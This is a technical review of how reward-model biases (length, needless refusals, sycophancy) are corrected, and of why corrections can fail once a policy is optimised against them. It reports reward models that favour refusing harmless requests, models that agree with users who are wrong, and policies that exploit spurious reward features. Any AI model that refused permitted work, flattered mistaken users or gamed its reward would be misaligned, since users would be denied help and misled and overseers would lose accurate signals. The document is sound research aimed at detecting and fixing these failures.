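| Subject | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
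|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 65.5% | 29.9% | 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 73.2% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 77.3% | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 89.1% |

The correction reduced the gap between easy and hard accuracy to almost zero for chat but had no effect for code. It overcorrected heavily on requests that should be answered, where easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points. The reward model then scored a short refusal higher than a full, helpful reply nearly half the time.

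Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause of the fall. They found 2,112 training pairs in which the loser was a refusal and the winner was an ordinary answer more than twice as long. An example would be a refusal to explain how to light a gas stove, paired with full instructions. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. The weight was negative for 27% of them, so retraining on those pairs taught the model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on the hard split was 14.6 points. The model had been learning from these pairs not to refuse harmless requests, and the pairs lost their influence largely because the right answers were long.

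Giving each of the five subjects its own target nearly removed the side effect, with a fall of 1.7 points. But the gain on the hard split dropped to 10.2 points, and the loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2 grew from 1.4 to 4.3 points. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

The measurements took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs, but developers can reuse the weights within a model family. The weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on a Llama model. A simpler reweighting by length alone overcorrected, leaving hard accuracy above easy accuracy, and lowered RewardBench 2 scores much more than these weights did.

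### What retraining offers and what it costs

A penalty requires a program that measures the feature being penalized, so it can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed. Borrowed answers and ties can weaken a preference for any feature that differs between the two answers, even one that nobody has identified. Patterning needs only a benchmark on which the bias causes errors. New pairs can also teach the reward model distinctions that a single penalty coefficient can't express, for instance that 300 words are too many for the egg question but reasonable for an essay.

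However, rewritten answers carry the rewriter's style. In the pairs where Kim and colleagues kept the length and worsened the content, GPT-4o-mini's text is always the rejected answer, so a reward model could do well on them by recognising that model's wording. Reward models already respond to model style, so there is a realistic risk of replacing one bias with another. Crome makes some answers better and others worse, so the rewriter's style predicts the label less well. Srivastava and colleagues also tried creating tied pairs by paraphrasing an answer. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and that its changes in style may not resemble those in the answers a reward model scores in use.

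Balancing the preference data requires no rewriter, but it discards some of the pairs. The longer answer wins in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, so keeping equal numbers of pairs won by longer and shorter answers discards at least 11% of WebGPT and 26% of RLCD. Balancing several features at once would discard more.

Mistakes are also harder to undo than with a penalty, because the developer has to find the pairs responsible, retrain the reward model, and then train a new policy. Curated data has left some reward models with a bias against long answers, as the tests on padded maths solutions showed. Overall scores may barely change when a new bias appears. In the patterning experiment, average accuracy on RM-Bench fell by only 0.4 points while the model was learning to favour needless refusals. It is therefore worth keeping the original pairs, recording which ones each correction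 added, dropped or relabelled, and testing each kind of prompt separately before training a policy.

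## Correcting sycophancy

Agreement is harder to correct than length. A program can count the words in a reply and subtract a penalty for them, but it can't tell from the reply alone whether agreeing was a mistake. For example, the reply "Yes, that's right" is correct if the user wrote "I think the capital of Australia is Canberra", but wrong if the user wrote "Sydney" instead.

A good correction for sycophancy reduces agreement with users when they are wrong without reducing it when they are right. Over-correction produces a reward that favours contradicting users who are right.

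Some deference to users can make a reward model more accurate. If the users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, a reward model that finds the right answer only 60% of the time by itself would do better if it always favored their answers. Sycophancy is therefore clearest when the reward model ranks the right answer first until a user suggests a wrong one.

### Agreement with users who are wrong

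Fein and colleagues looked for such cases in multiple-choice questions. For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added to the prompt a sentence in which the user suggested a right or wrong answer, and scored the options again. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the user's suggestion.

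| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A perfect reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen AI model looks nearly perfect if we test it only with users who are right, but a wrong suggestion overturned its correct ranking more than half the time. DeBERTa followed the user about 60% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, so we can't use its agreement to tell whether the user is right.

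In the second column, the Llama-based Skywork model ranked another option first 11% of the time after the user endorsed the correct one, even though it had ranked the correct option first on all of these questions before the endorsement. This could be a bias against agreeing with the user, or the model's rankings may shift with any change to the prompt. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a suggestion would help distinguish these explanations.

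### Removing a direction for agreement

Fein and colleagues also tried the probe method that had worked for hedging. They built the probe's direction from pairs of responses in which one gave the answer the user had suggested and the other gave a different answer. The direction therefore represents agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right.

The next table shows the effect of removing it, as unweighted averages over four sets of questions. Wrongful agreement again covers questions that the reward model answers correctly by itself. Rightful agreement now covers questions that the reward model gets wrong by itself, so it measures how often a correct suggestion fixes the model's mistake.

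| Reward model | Wrongful, before | Wrongful, after | Rightful, before | Rightful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |

For every model, rightful agreement fell by more than wrongful agreement. The correction didn't improve both figures for any of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set. Rightful agreement fell in 18, and in the other two it rose by two points or less while wrongful agreement also rose. The worst case was the Allen AI model on school maths problems, where wrongful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and rightful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

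Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Suppose the Qwen-based 8B model answers 80% of questions correctly without help. Removing the direction would then improve its overall accuracy only if fewer than about 63% of users' suggestions were right. For the Allen AI model, the break-even point is about 12%. (This ignores any change on questions where the user and the reward model were both right.)

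A more specific direction might do better, but it may not exist. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish agreement with a user who is right from agreement with a user who is wrong. These classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing, while similar classifiers for length had scored close to 1. This isn't very surprising, since telling the two kinds of agreement apart requires knowing whether the user is right, and a reward model that represented this clearly could already have used it in its score.

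### Subtracting a sycophancy score

An earlier attempt used the probe to build an opposing reward term. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier on a reward model's activations to recognise sycophantic responses, using four sets of labelled examples. They then subtracted λ × S from the reward r, where S is the classifier's output, and chose λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward across 32 responses to the same prompt. This is a strong correction, because if r and S were independent and normally distributed, selecting by the corrected reward would achieve only 80% of the gain in r from selecting by r alone.

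In the test, a language model gave feedback on 300 poems. The user said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or gave no opinion, and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback given after each opinion was more positive than the feedback given without one. The positivity gap is the percentage of the time it was more positive when the user liked the poem, minus the percentage when the user disliked it. For example, 80% and 30% would give a gap of 50 points. As best-of-N drew more candidates, up to 32, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the corrected one.

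A narrower gap shows that the user's opinion influenced the feedback less, but not that the feedback got better. The gap would also close if the model praised every poem, attacked every poem or wrote only vague remarks. The main results don't cover accuracy, answer quality or agreement with users who were right, and they include no reinforcement learning run. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control and performance to future work.

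There is also little evidence about what the classifier detects. It was meant to recognise sycophancy without reacting to agreement as such. As a check, the researchers looked at its scores for the individual words of one response to a question about whether to stick to your values or adapt them to avoid conflict. Words such as "authenticity" and "integrity" got the least sycophantic scores, but a classifier that had only learned to associate such words with independence would give the same result.

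### The smallest penalty that prevents amplification

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty from their condition for when optimisation amplifies sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the reference policy's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing answers and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. Exact optimisation makes agreement more common when m₁ is greater than m₀. The penalty on each agreeing answer is

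λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the mistake 20% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 1.0, every correcting answer scores 0.7, and β is 0.1. Without a penalty, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(3), or about 20, so the trained policy agrees 83% of the time. The formula gives a penalty of 0.3, which returns the rate to 20%. If the reference policy had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the same reward gap would have raised the rate to 2%, so a policy that reliably corrects mistakes before training is much less vulnerable.

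The difference in average scores isn't always enough to set the penalty. Suppose instead that correcting answers all score 1.0, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.8 and the other 10% score 1.8. Correcting answers score 0.1 higher on average, but at β = 0.1 the penalty has to be 0.57 because of the agreeing answers that score 1.8.

Among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference policy, the penalised policy is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. The penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so training still favours the same answers among those that agree with a mistake and among those that correct it. But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. If the reference policy agrees with 20% of mistakes, the trained policy will too, and reducing that figure would take a larger penalty.

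The correction applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, which protects agreement with users who are right. The developer therefore has to know which users are wrong and which answers agree with them. This is feasible for factual questions with known answers, though rewarding correct answers directly might be simpler. A request for feedback on a business plan has no known correct answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, a small classifier or a probe to detect agreement, and warn that any such detector will make errors that optimisation can exploit. Detection is also difficult because users often only imply their opinion, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsement.

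Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would also take too much compute at scale, so they derive a version that uses a single λ for all prompts where the user is wrong. This version guarantees only that average agreement across those prompts doesn't rise.

Their experiments support the diagnosis. For factual questions that the user was mistaken about, they produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer. A model also agreed with mistakes more often after PPO training than before.

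However, they didn't train a model with the penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman's results as empirical support for the single-λ version, but that experiment penalised sycophancy scores on every prompt, whether or not the user was wrong. The theory also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Penalising agreement with mistaken users could therefore teach the network to contradict users more generally, and only an experiment can show how large this effect is.

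### Changing whose preferences count

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this gap. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive.

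This differs from annotators usually preferring agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine of ten comparisons, but only 2% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so answers that correct the user get the higher average reward. A few firm rejections of a flattering falsehood can outweigh many mild preferences for one.

People who share a user's misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that preference data produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers than when someone else does. They don't test this, but it fits the result mentioned earlier from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found a large preference for agreement with false moral and interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts.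 However, the datasets in that comparison also differ in other ways.

A developer can also change how much weight each kind of feedback gets. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals during training. If that was the cause, giving those signals less weight would address the problem, and the developer wouldn't need to detect when a response agrees with the user.

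### Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion

A different approach is to check whether the model's judgment changed because of what the user wanted to hear, which doesn't require knowing who is right. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used this approach in a rubric-based reward. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a public statement of how Claude should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

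To set the weights, they gave a model the constitution, had it rank candidate answers by how well each followed the principles, and fitted the weights that best predicted the rankings. They did this separately with three models. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet with Gemma 3 12B the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so more sycophantic answers earned a higher reward. With Qwen3 14B the weight was near zero, and with GPT-OSS 20B it was negative. Evidently, instructing a model to follow a written principle doesn't guarantee that its rankings will reflect that principle. In an ordinary reward model this incentive would have been hidden, but here a developer can read the weight and change it.

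Gaebler and colleagues replaced the first version of the sycophancy item, which measured features such as praise, because praise may be deserved. In the new version, a grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and compares the substance of the two answers. A second item, "performative independence", measures movement away from what the user wants to hear.

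Suppose a model rates an essay 3 out of 5 when the user expresses no opinion. If the user says they love the essay, a rating of 5 counts as sycophancy and a rating of 1 counts as performative independence. If the model would have rated the essay 5 without the user's opinion, it can still give a 5 without penalty. The corrected reward subtracts the same multiple of the sycophancy and performative independence scores, so a model can't earn a higher reward by becoming contrary.

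They tested the correction on poems and mathematical solutions. For each text, they had the model write five pieces of feedback, one justifying each rating from 1 to 5, and trained it on the piece with the highest corrected reward. They then measured how much the model's average rating differed between users who said they liked a text and users who said they disliked it. Raising the penalty substantially narrowed this difference for all three models, including on arguments, which they had left out of training. At the strongest settings, the difference was smaller than for any existing model they compared.

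Some difference remained even when the selection prioritised a low sycophancy score over everything else. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, since a sycophantic answer with a mistakenly low score can still be selected. They also fitted a version of the reward that could not give undesirable behaviours a positive weight, which rules out an incentive like the one found with Gemma. Raising the penalty in this version narrowed the difference in ratings similarly.

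Accuracy on MMLU showed no consistent decline as the penalty rose. But the test had only 200 questions, so it could have missed a drop of several points, and Gaebler and colleagues trained one model at each setting. They also selected from ready-made answers, and they note that the results may differ when a model generates its own answers during reinforcement learning and has more opportunity to exploit the grader.

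The comparison can't detect a model that flatters everyone. Such a model will praise an essay whether or not the user has expressed an opinion, so the two answers match and the penalty is zero. Correcting this flattery requires a separate measure of whether the praise is accurate. The comparison can also penalise a model for sensibly deferring to a better-informed user. To limit this, the grader's instructions keep all information relevant to the task and remove only the opinion. The model can still change its verdict on a proof if the user points out an error, but a bare "I think the answer is 12" should have no effect. Under that standard, the rescues in Fein and colleagues' second table would count as faults.

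### Tests that use a stock phrase

DIR and the factored reward model, two of the training methods described earlier, were evaluated on what their developers call tests of sycophancy, but both tests measure something narrower.

To test DIR, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some answers in a preference dataset and varied how often the winning answer was the one with the phrase. They then compared accuracy on unaltered test pairs with accuracy on pairs whose losing answer began with the phrase. The table shows the results when they altered 80% of the training data.

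| Share of inserted phrases on the winner | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, phrase on loser | DIR, unaltered | DIR, phrase on loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 92.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

A reward model that ignored the phrase would have the same accuracy on both sets of test pairs. In the last row, where the phrase appeared mostly in winning responses during training, the ordinary model lost 6.7 points and DIR lost 1.0, so DIR clearly reduced the bias. In the middle row, the phrase was equally common in winning and losing responses, yet DIR gained 4.1 points when the loser began with it. That suggests a mild over-correction into a bias against the phrase, but it may be noise, because DIR lost 0.7 points in the same comparison when 40% of the data was altered.

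To test the factored model, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of winning answers and 20% of losing ones in the training data, then to test answers at random. On test data from the same source, the factored model's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with unaltered training data, and an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. On four other datasets, the average drops were 1.1 and 5.8 points.

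These are good results for resisting an uninformative phrase, but neither test depends on whether the user has said something false. The phrase in the second test doesn't express agreement with a belief. A reward model could ignore both phrases and still prefer an answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital because the user did. "Yes, you are right" is also a good way to begin an answer to someone who is right, and learning to penalise it would make a reward model worse.

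### Detecting a contrary or cold model

Fein and colleagues warn that simple corrections can suppress desirable agreement, and their probe results show this happening in reward models. There is much less evidence about how such corrections would affect the policies trained with them.

A developer can check for over-correction by testing with users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and by recording what the model answers when the user expresses no opinion:

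| Answer without the user's opinion | User then suggests | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right | A wrong answer | The model switches to it (sycophancy) |
| Right | The same answer | The model abandons it (contrariness) |
| Wrong | The right answer, with a good reason | The model ignores the reason (stubbornness) |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | The model becomes more confident (sycophancy) |

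The third case needs a reason as well as an answer, because developers can disagree about how much a model should trust an unsupported opinion. Repeating each question without a suggestion would show how often the answer changes by chance.

Coldness needs to be measured separately from sycophancy, because a model can be warm towards a user and still tell them they are wrong. Gaebler and colleagues warn that penalising outward signs of sycophancy, such as praise, may make a model less receptive without making its judgments more independent. Their grader therefore ignores tone and warmth, so "I can see why you'd think so, but the capital is Canberra" is penalised no more than a blunt "No, Canberra".

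## Testing whether a correction holds under optimisation

A correction can pass every test on a fixed set of answers and still make the trained model worse. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to reward models usually having several biases, towards features that tend to occur together in the answers a language model writes. When a developer removes the reward for length, training still optimises for everything else the score rewards, and the language model may end up writing answers with more or less confidence, flattery or formatting than before. They cite Zhiheng Li and colleagues, who found that stopping an image classifier from using one shortcut made it rely more on another.

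The usual check on a correction does not test whether it holds under optimisation. A developer fits a slope of score on length, subtracts the fitted length effect from the score, and confirms that the slope is now zero. This check automatically passes on the answers used for the fit. Optimisation then moves the policy towards other answers, on which the developer has not checked the correction.

### Classifying the outcome

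Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies that start from the same reference policy, one optimised against the original score and one against the corrected score. They ask whether the second policy has higher true quality, and whether the two policies differ in the average of any other spurious feature.

| True quality | No off-target feature moved | An off-target feature moved |
|---|---|---|
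| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Over-correction | Harmful substitution |

When a correction targets length, a contaminated success is one where answers improve overall but also sound more certain than they should, and the gain outweighs the harm. The correction will probably have no effect if length already had little influence on the policy.

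These labels show which measures changed together, but they don't establish that one change caused another. The GRPO run with the heaviest length penalty counts as harmful substitution because accuracy fell while confidence rose, even if the two were unrelated. A change in either direction also counts, so a length correction that happens to make answers less flattering is labelled a "contaminated" success, even though the side effect is welcome. Substitution in the ordinary sense is narrower and means that the model exploits another feature more.

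A reward is usually called over-corrected if it disfavours the feature at equal quality or has lost information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues instead use "over-correction" for an outcome of optimisation in which quality fell and no other spurious feature changed. A reward that is over-corrected in the usual sense can be harmless if the policy barely responds to it, while a correction that removes exactly the bias can still lower the quality of the trained policy.

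### Four outcomes from identical tests

Lamparth and colleagues construct an example with three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, the score is the sum of all three, and the correction subtracts length.

Among the reference policy's answers, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and confidence and quality don't correlate. If training reaches the exact optimum, the average of each feature ends up at its covariance with the score, divided by β. Set β to 1. Under the original score, average quality is then quality's covariance with length, plus its covariance with confidence (zero), plus its own variance (one). Removing length from the score removes the first of these terms, and the same reasoning applies to confidence:

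change in confidence = −covariance of length and confidence

change in quality = −covariance of length and quality

Four reference policies with different covariances give four different outcomes. (The third needs only a small positive covariance between length and quality, here 0.1.)

| Outcome | Covariance, length and confidence | Covariance, length and quality | Confidence, before and after | Quality, before and after |
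|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Contaminated success | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.0 |
| Over-correction | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0 |

The corrected policy reaches the same quality in every row, but the uncorrected policy's quality varies. In the first row, the reference policy's longer answers are worse, so rewarding length held quality back. In the last row, its longer answers are better, so the length bias happened to raise quality, and correcting it removes that benefit.

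No test on the fixed data can distinguish these four cases, because the test answers, the score, the correction and the true reward are the same in each. Accuracy, win rates and correlations are therefore the same too, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

Confidence falls in the row labelled "harmful substitution". If the covariance between length and confidence were changed to −0.5, confidence would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, which is substitution in the ordinary sense, and the argument would work just as well.

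The last row is also partly an effect of scale. Removing length shrinks the standard deviation of scores across that reference policy's answers from 2 to 1.41, so the same β holds the policy closer to its starting point. Even a perfect reward, measuring only quality, would reach just 1.0 at β = 1, compared with 1.5 for the biased score, and would count as over-correction. In the one-feature example, the same problem made the uncorrected score look best at a fixed β.

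Rescaling the corrected scores to their original spread changes some of the labels. Quality in the third row then rises from 1.1 to 1.45 instead of falling. In the last row it still falls, but only from 1.5 to 1.41, while a perfect reward reaches 2.0. The correction now improves quality for three of the reference policies and lowers it slightly for the fourth. The developer still can't determine from the fixed tests which policy resembles the model about to be trained.

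### What the theorem rules out

The general result is an existence theorem. For any β, there are four reference policies for which every measurement on the fixed test data agrees, but the optimised policies fall into the four classes in the table. Making the test longer or adding questions about sycophancy to questions about length doesn't solve this problem, because the developer is still measuring answers that the optimised policy didn't write.

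The theorem assumes the test data come from somewhere other than the reference policy, and it doesn't show that fixed tests are uninformative or that any particular correction fails. If the test answers are sampled from the reference policy and β is known, the developer can estimate what the optimised policy would write by weighting each answer by exp(score/β) and normalising the weights for each prompt. Doing this with both scores estimates the change in quality and in every measured feature without any training.

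Reweighting becomes unreliable when optimisation favours answers that the reference policy rarely writes. If scores are normally distributed with a variance of 3, a thousand reweighted answers are equivalent to about 50 unweighted ones at β = 1. At β = 0.5, it takes about 160,000 reweighted answers to match one unweighted answer.

Tests based only on rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores, even when the reference policy is fixed. Halving every score leaves the rankings, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, but the trained policy behaves as if β had doubled.

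The effect of a correction also depends on the data used to fit it. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a bias that equals length plus its square. The fitted slope is 1.0 for answers of average length but −1.4 for answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, so the second correction becomes a bonus for length. They then optimise from one reference policy, in which longer answers are somewhat better. Quality falls by 0.10 with the first correction and rises by 0.14 with the second. Corrections fitted to human preferences and to an AI judge's preferences could differ in the same way.

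If a developer can measure true quality and every spurious feature in the answers of both optimised policies, the averages are enough to determine the correction's class, since the classes are defined by these quantities. This result also covers DPO and retraining on new data, because it depends only on the two policies and not on the details of the correction.

### How well fixed tests do in practice

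An existence theorem shows that fixed tests can mislead, but not how often they do. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes an experiment with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The researchers optimised a policy against each one and measured the policy's regret, meaning how far it fell short on a reward model that stood in for true quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy performance was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Accuracy was therefore a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies with quite different regret.

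The link between pairwise accuracy and low regret can be stronger. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reports a test of best-of-32 on five benchmarks with checkable answers, using 14 scorers, one of which scores only by length. The median rank correlation between the two measures was 0.86. However, this test is close to the exception in the theorem, because accuracy was measured on the same sampled answers that best-of-32 chose from. The result is a good reason to test reward models on the policy's own answers.

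Reinforcement learning is harder to predict. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its benchmark scores track best-of-N results well but only separate poor reward models from decent ones under PPO. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. A correction that works with one starting model may therefore fail with another, as one would expect from the theorem.

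Fixed tests can also miss an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues in which extra training changed a reward model's accuracy on preference data by at most one point. But people found the policy trained against the model with extra training useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained against the original.

### Thirty published methods

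None of the 30 published works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey, most of them about length, reported enough to certify a success.

- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting.
- Twelve others reported better policies but didn't measure the off-target features needed to rule out substitution.
- The remaining thirteen didn't measure the correction's effect on policy quality, or didn't separate it from other changes.

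The five failures don't mean that five methods are useless. One is a balancing method that Bu and colleagues tested as a baseline, and their own method did better. Two others are counted as failures because of the best-of-64 comparison, where each helped some reward models and harmed others.

Another of the five depends on whether a single result was statistically significant. In one of Park and colleagues' settings for the DPO length penalty, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. With 256 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' estimate. However, each figure comes from one training run, and this was one of several settings.

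Between them, the other works tracked only two off-target features in optimised policies, length and refusals. This gap is more serious than the number of failures. Srivastava and colleagues, who tracked both features, found that best-of-N with Crome chose refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than with the ordinary reward model. None of the works measured confidence, even though a length penalty discourages hedging. The best-of-64 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues has the same gap, so they can't tell whether its failures were over-correction or substitution.

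### A link between length and sycophancy

Substitution requires correlated features, so Lamparth and colleagues checked whether length and sycophancy were correlated. They used a dataset from Cheng and colleagues containing 2,000 posts about conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Eight language models had written 14,375 open-ended replies to the posts, and an AI judge had labelled whether each reply endorsed the poster's actions.

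Endorsing replies were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). The researchers found no reliable link with length when they instead used a yes-or-no verdict that each model had given separately. That verdict agreed with the endorsement label only 72% of the time, and it came from a different query than the reply whose length they measured.

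A difference of 124.5 characters, about 20 English words, can be enough to matter. With a penalty of 0.3 per 100 words and a β of 0.1, 20 extra words lower the reward by 0.06. If endorsing replies are otherwise like the rest, exact optimisation then multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 1.8 compared with training without the penalty. An endorsement rate of 39%, the average in this dataset, would become 54%.

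Substitution could happen this way, but the evidence doesn't demonstrate it. The data are observational, and two of the eight models showed no such difference in their raw average lengths. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly, but the starting model already changed its answer after 72% of objections, which left little room for an increase.

Correcting one bias can also reduce another. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became more verbose and more sycophantic. A length penalty might then reduce sycophancy. A developer has to measure whether correcting one bias increases or reduces the other in the model they plan to train.

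### Whether the standard is too strict

To claim success under this standard, a developer must compare optimised policies and show that quality rose and no other spurious feature changed. Lamparth and colleagues also ask for the spread of scores before and after the correction, and for results with at least two reference policies of different lineages.

It is reasonable to expect most of this testing from anyone who publishes a claim that a method removes a bias. It also doesn't take much compute, since best-of-N requires no training and the same sampled answers can be used for both scores.

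A correction need not leave every other feature unchanged to be worth using. Shorter answers contain fewer list items and exclamation marks, and a small change in confidence may be harmless when accuracy improves. Changes in off-target features matter only because quality measures are incomplete, as the multiple-choice test was in the GRPO experiment. With a complete measure, any harm from those changes would already show up as lower quality.

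By default, Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as having moved if its change exceeds the margin of error, and they don't adjust for the number of features. With ten independent features that haven't changed and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to have moved. This test can also miss a real change if a developer measures confidence badly, because the margin of error will be wide. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a change of that size.

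The standard is lenient in other respects. It covers only the features on the developer's list, so passing it can show at most that no substitution occurred among those features. It compares averages, so it would miss a model that became overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. It also ignores changes in any feature that carries some information about quality, which may include length.

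### A test procedure

Best-of-N takes less compute than training, so it is the natural first test, but it can't replace training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that human labellers judged best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward to be of similar quality, so best-of-N results are informative. But best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so it can't reveal a problem with the spread of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

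A practical test therefore uses both:

1. Choose two reference policies from different model families, including the one that will be trained. List the off-target features, with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and add refusals, formatting and anything an audit of the reward model has turned up. If length is the target, still record it. Decide how large a change in each would matter.
2. Sample answers from both policies to prompts that played no part in fitting the correction. Score them with the original and the corrected reward. Record the standard deviation of each set of scores within prompts, and rescale the corrected scores to match the original.
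3. Run best-of-N with both rewards on the same candidates. Drop any correction that clearly lowers quality at every strength.
4. For the corrections that remain, run short training with the original and the corrected reward, using several seeds and the same β.
5. Measure quality with checked answers or expert grades, and include open-ended questions. If an AI judge is necessary, give it different instructions from those behind the reward, or it may share the reward's mistakes.
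6. Measure confidence together with accuracy, so that a justified rise doesn't count as a fault. Measure sycophancy with users who are right as well as users who are wrong.
7. If quality fails to rise, repeat the test at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction, to tell a correction that is too strong from one with the wrong target, which removes useful information at any strength.

The last step can give misleading results without the rescaling in step 2. In the over-correction row of the four-case example, quality at β = 1 is 1.5 with no correction, 1.25 at half strength and 1.0 at full strength. A developer would conclude that the correction had the wrong target, although length was a pure bias in that case. After rescaling, the figures are 1.50, 1.51 and 1.41, so the half-strength correction does not reduce quality.

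Even then, the sweep covers only one bias at a time. Length was useful in that example because it partly made up for the reward model's bias towards confidence. Correcting both biases and rescaling would raise quality to 2.0. A correction that doesn't help at any strength is therefore worth testing together with a correction for another known bias before giving up on it.

If the correction performs differently on the two reference policies, the developer shouldn't average the results. A correction that helps one model and harms another is still usable with the first, but the developer should test it again whenever the starting model changes.
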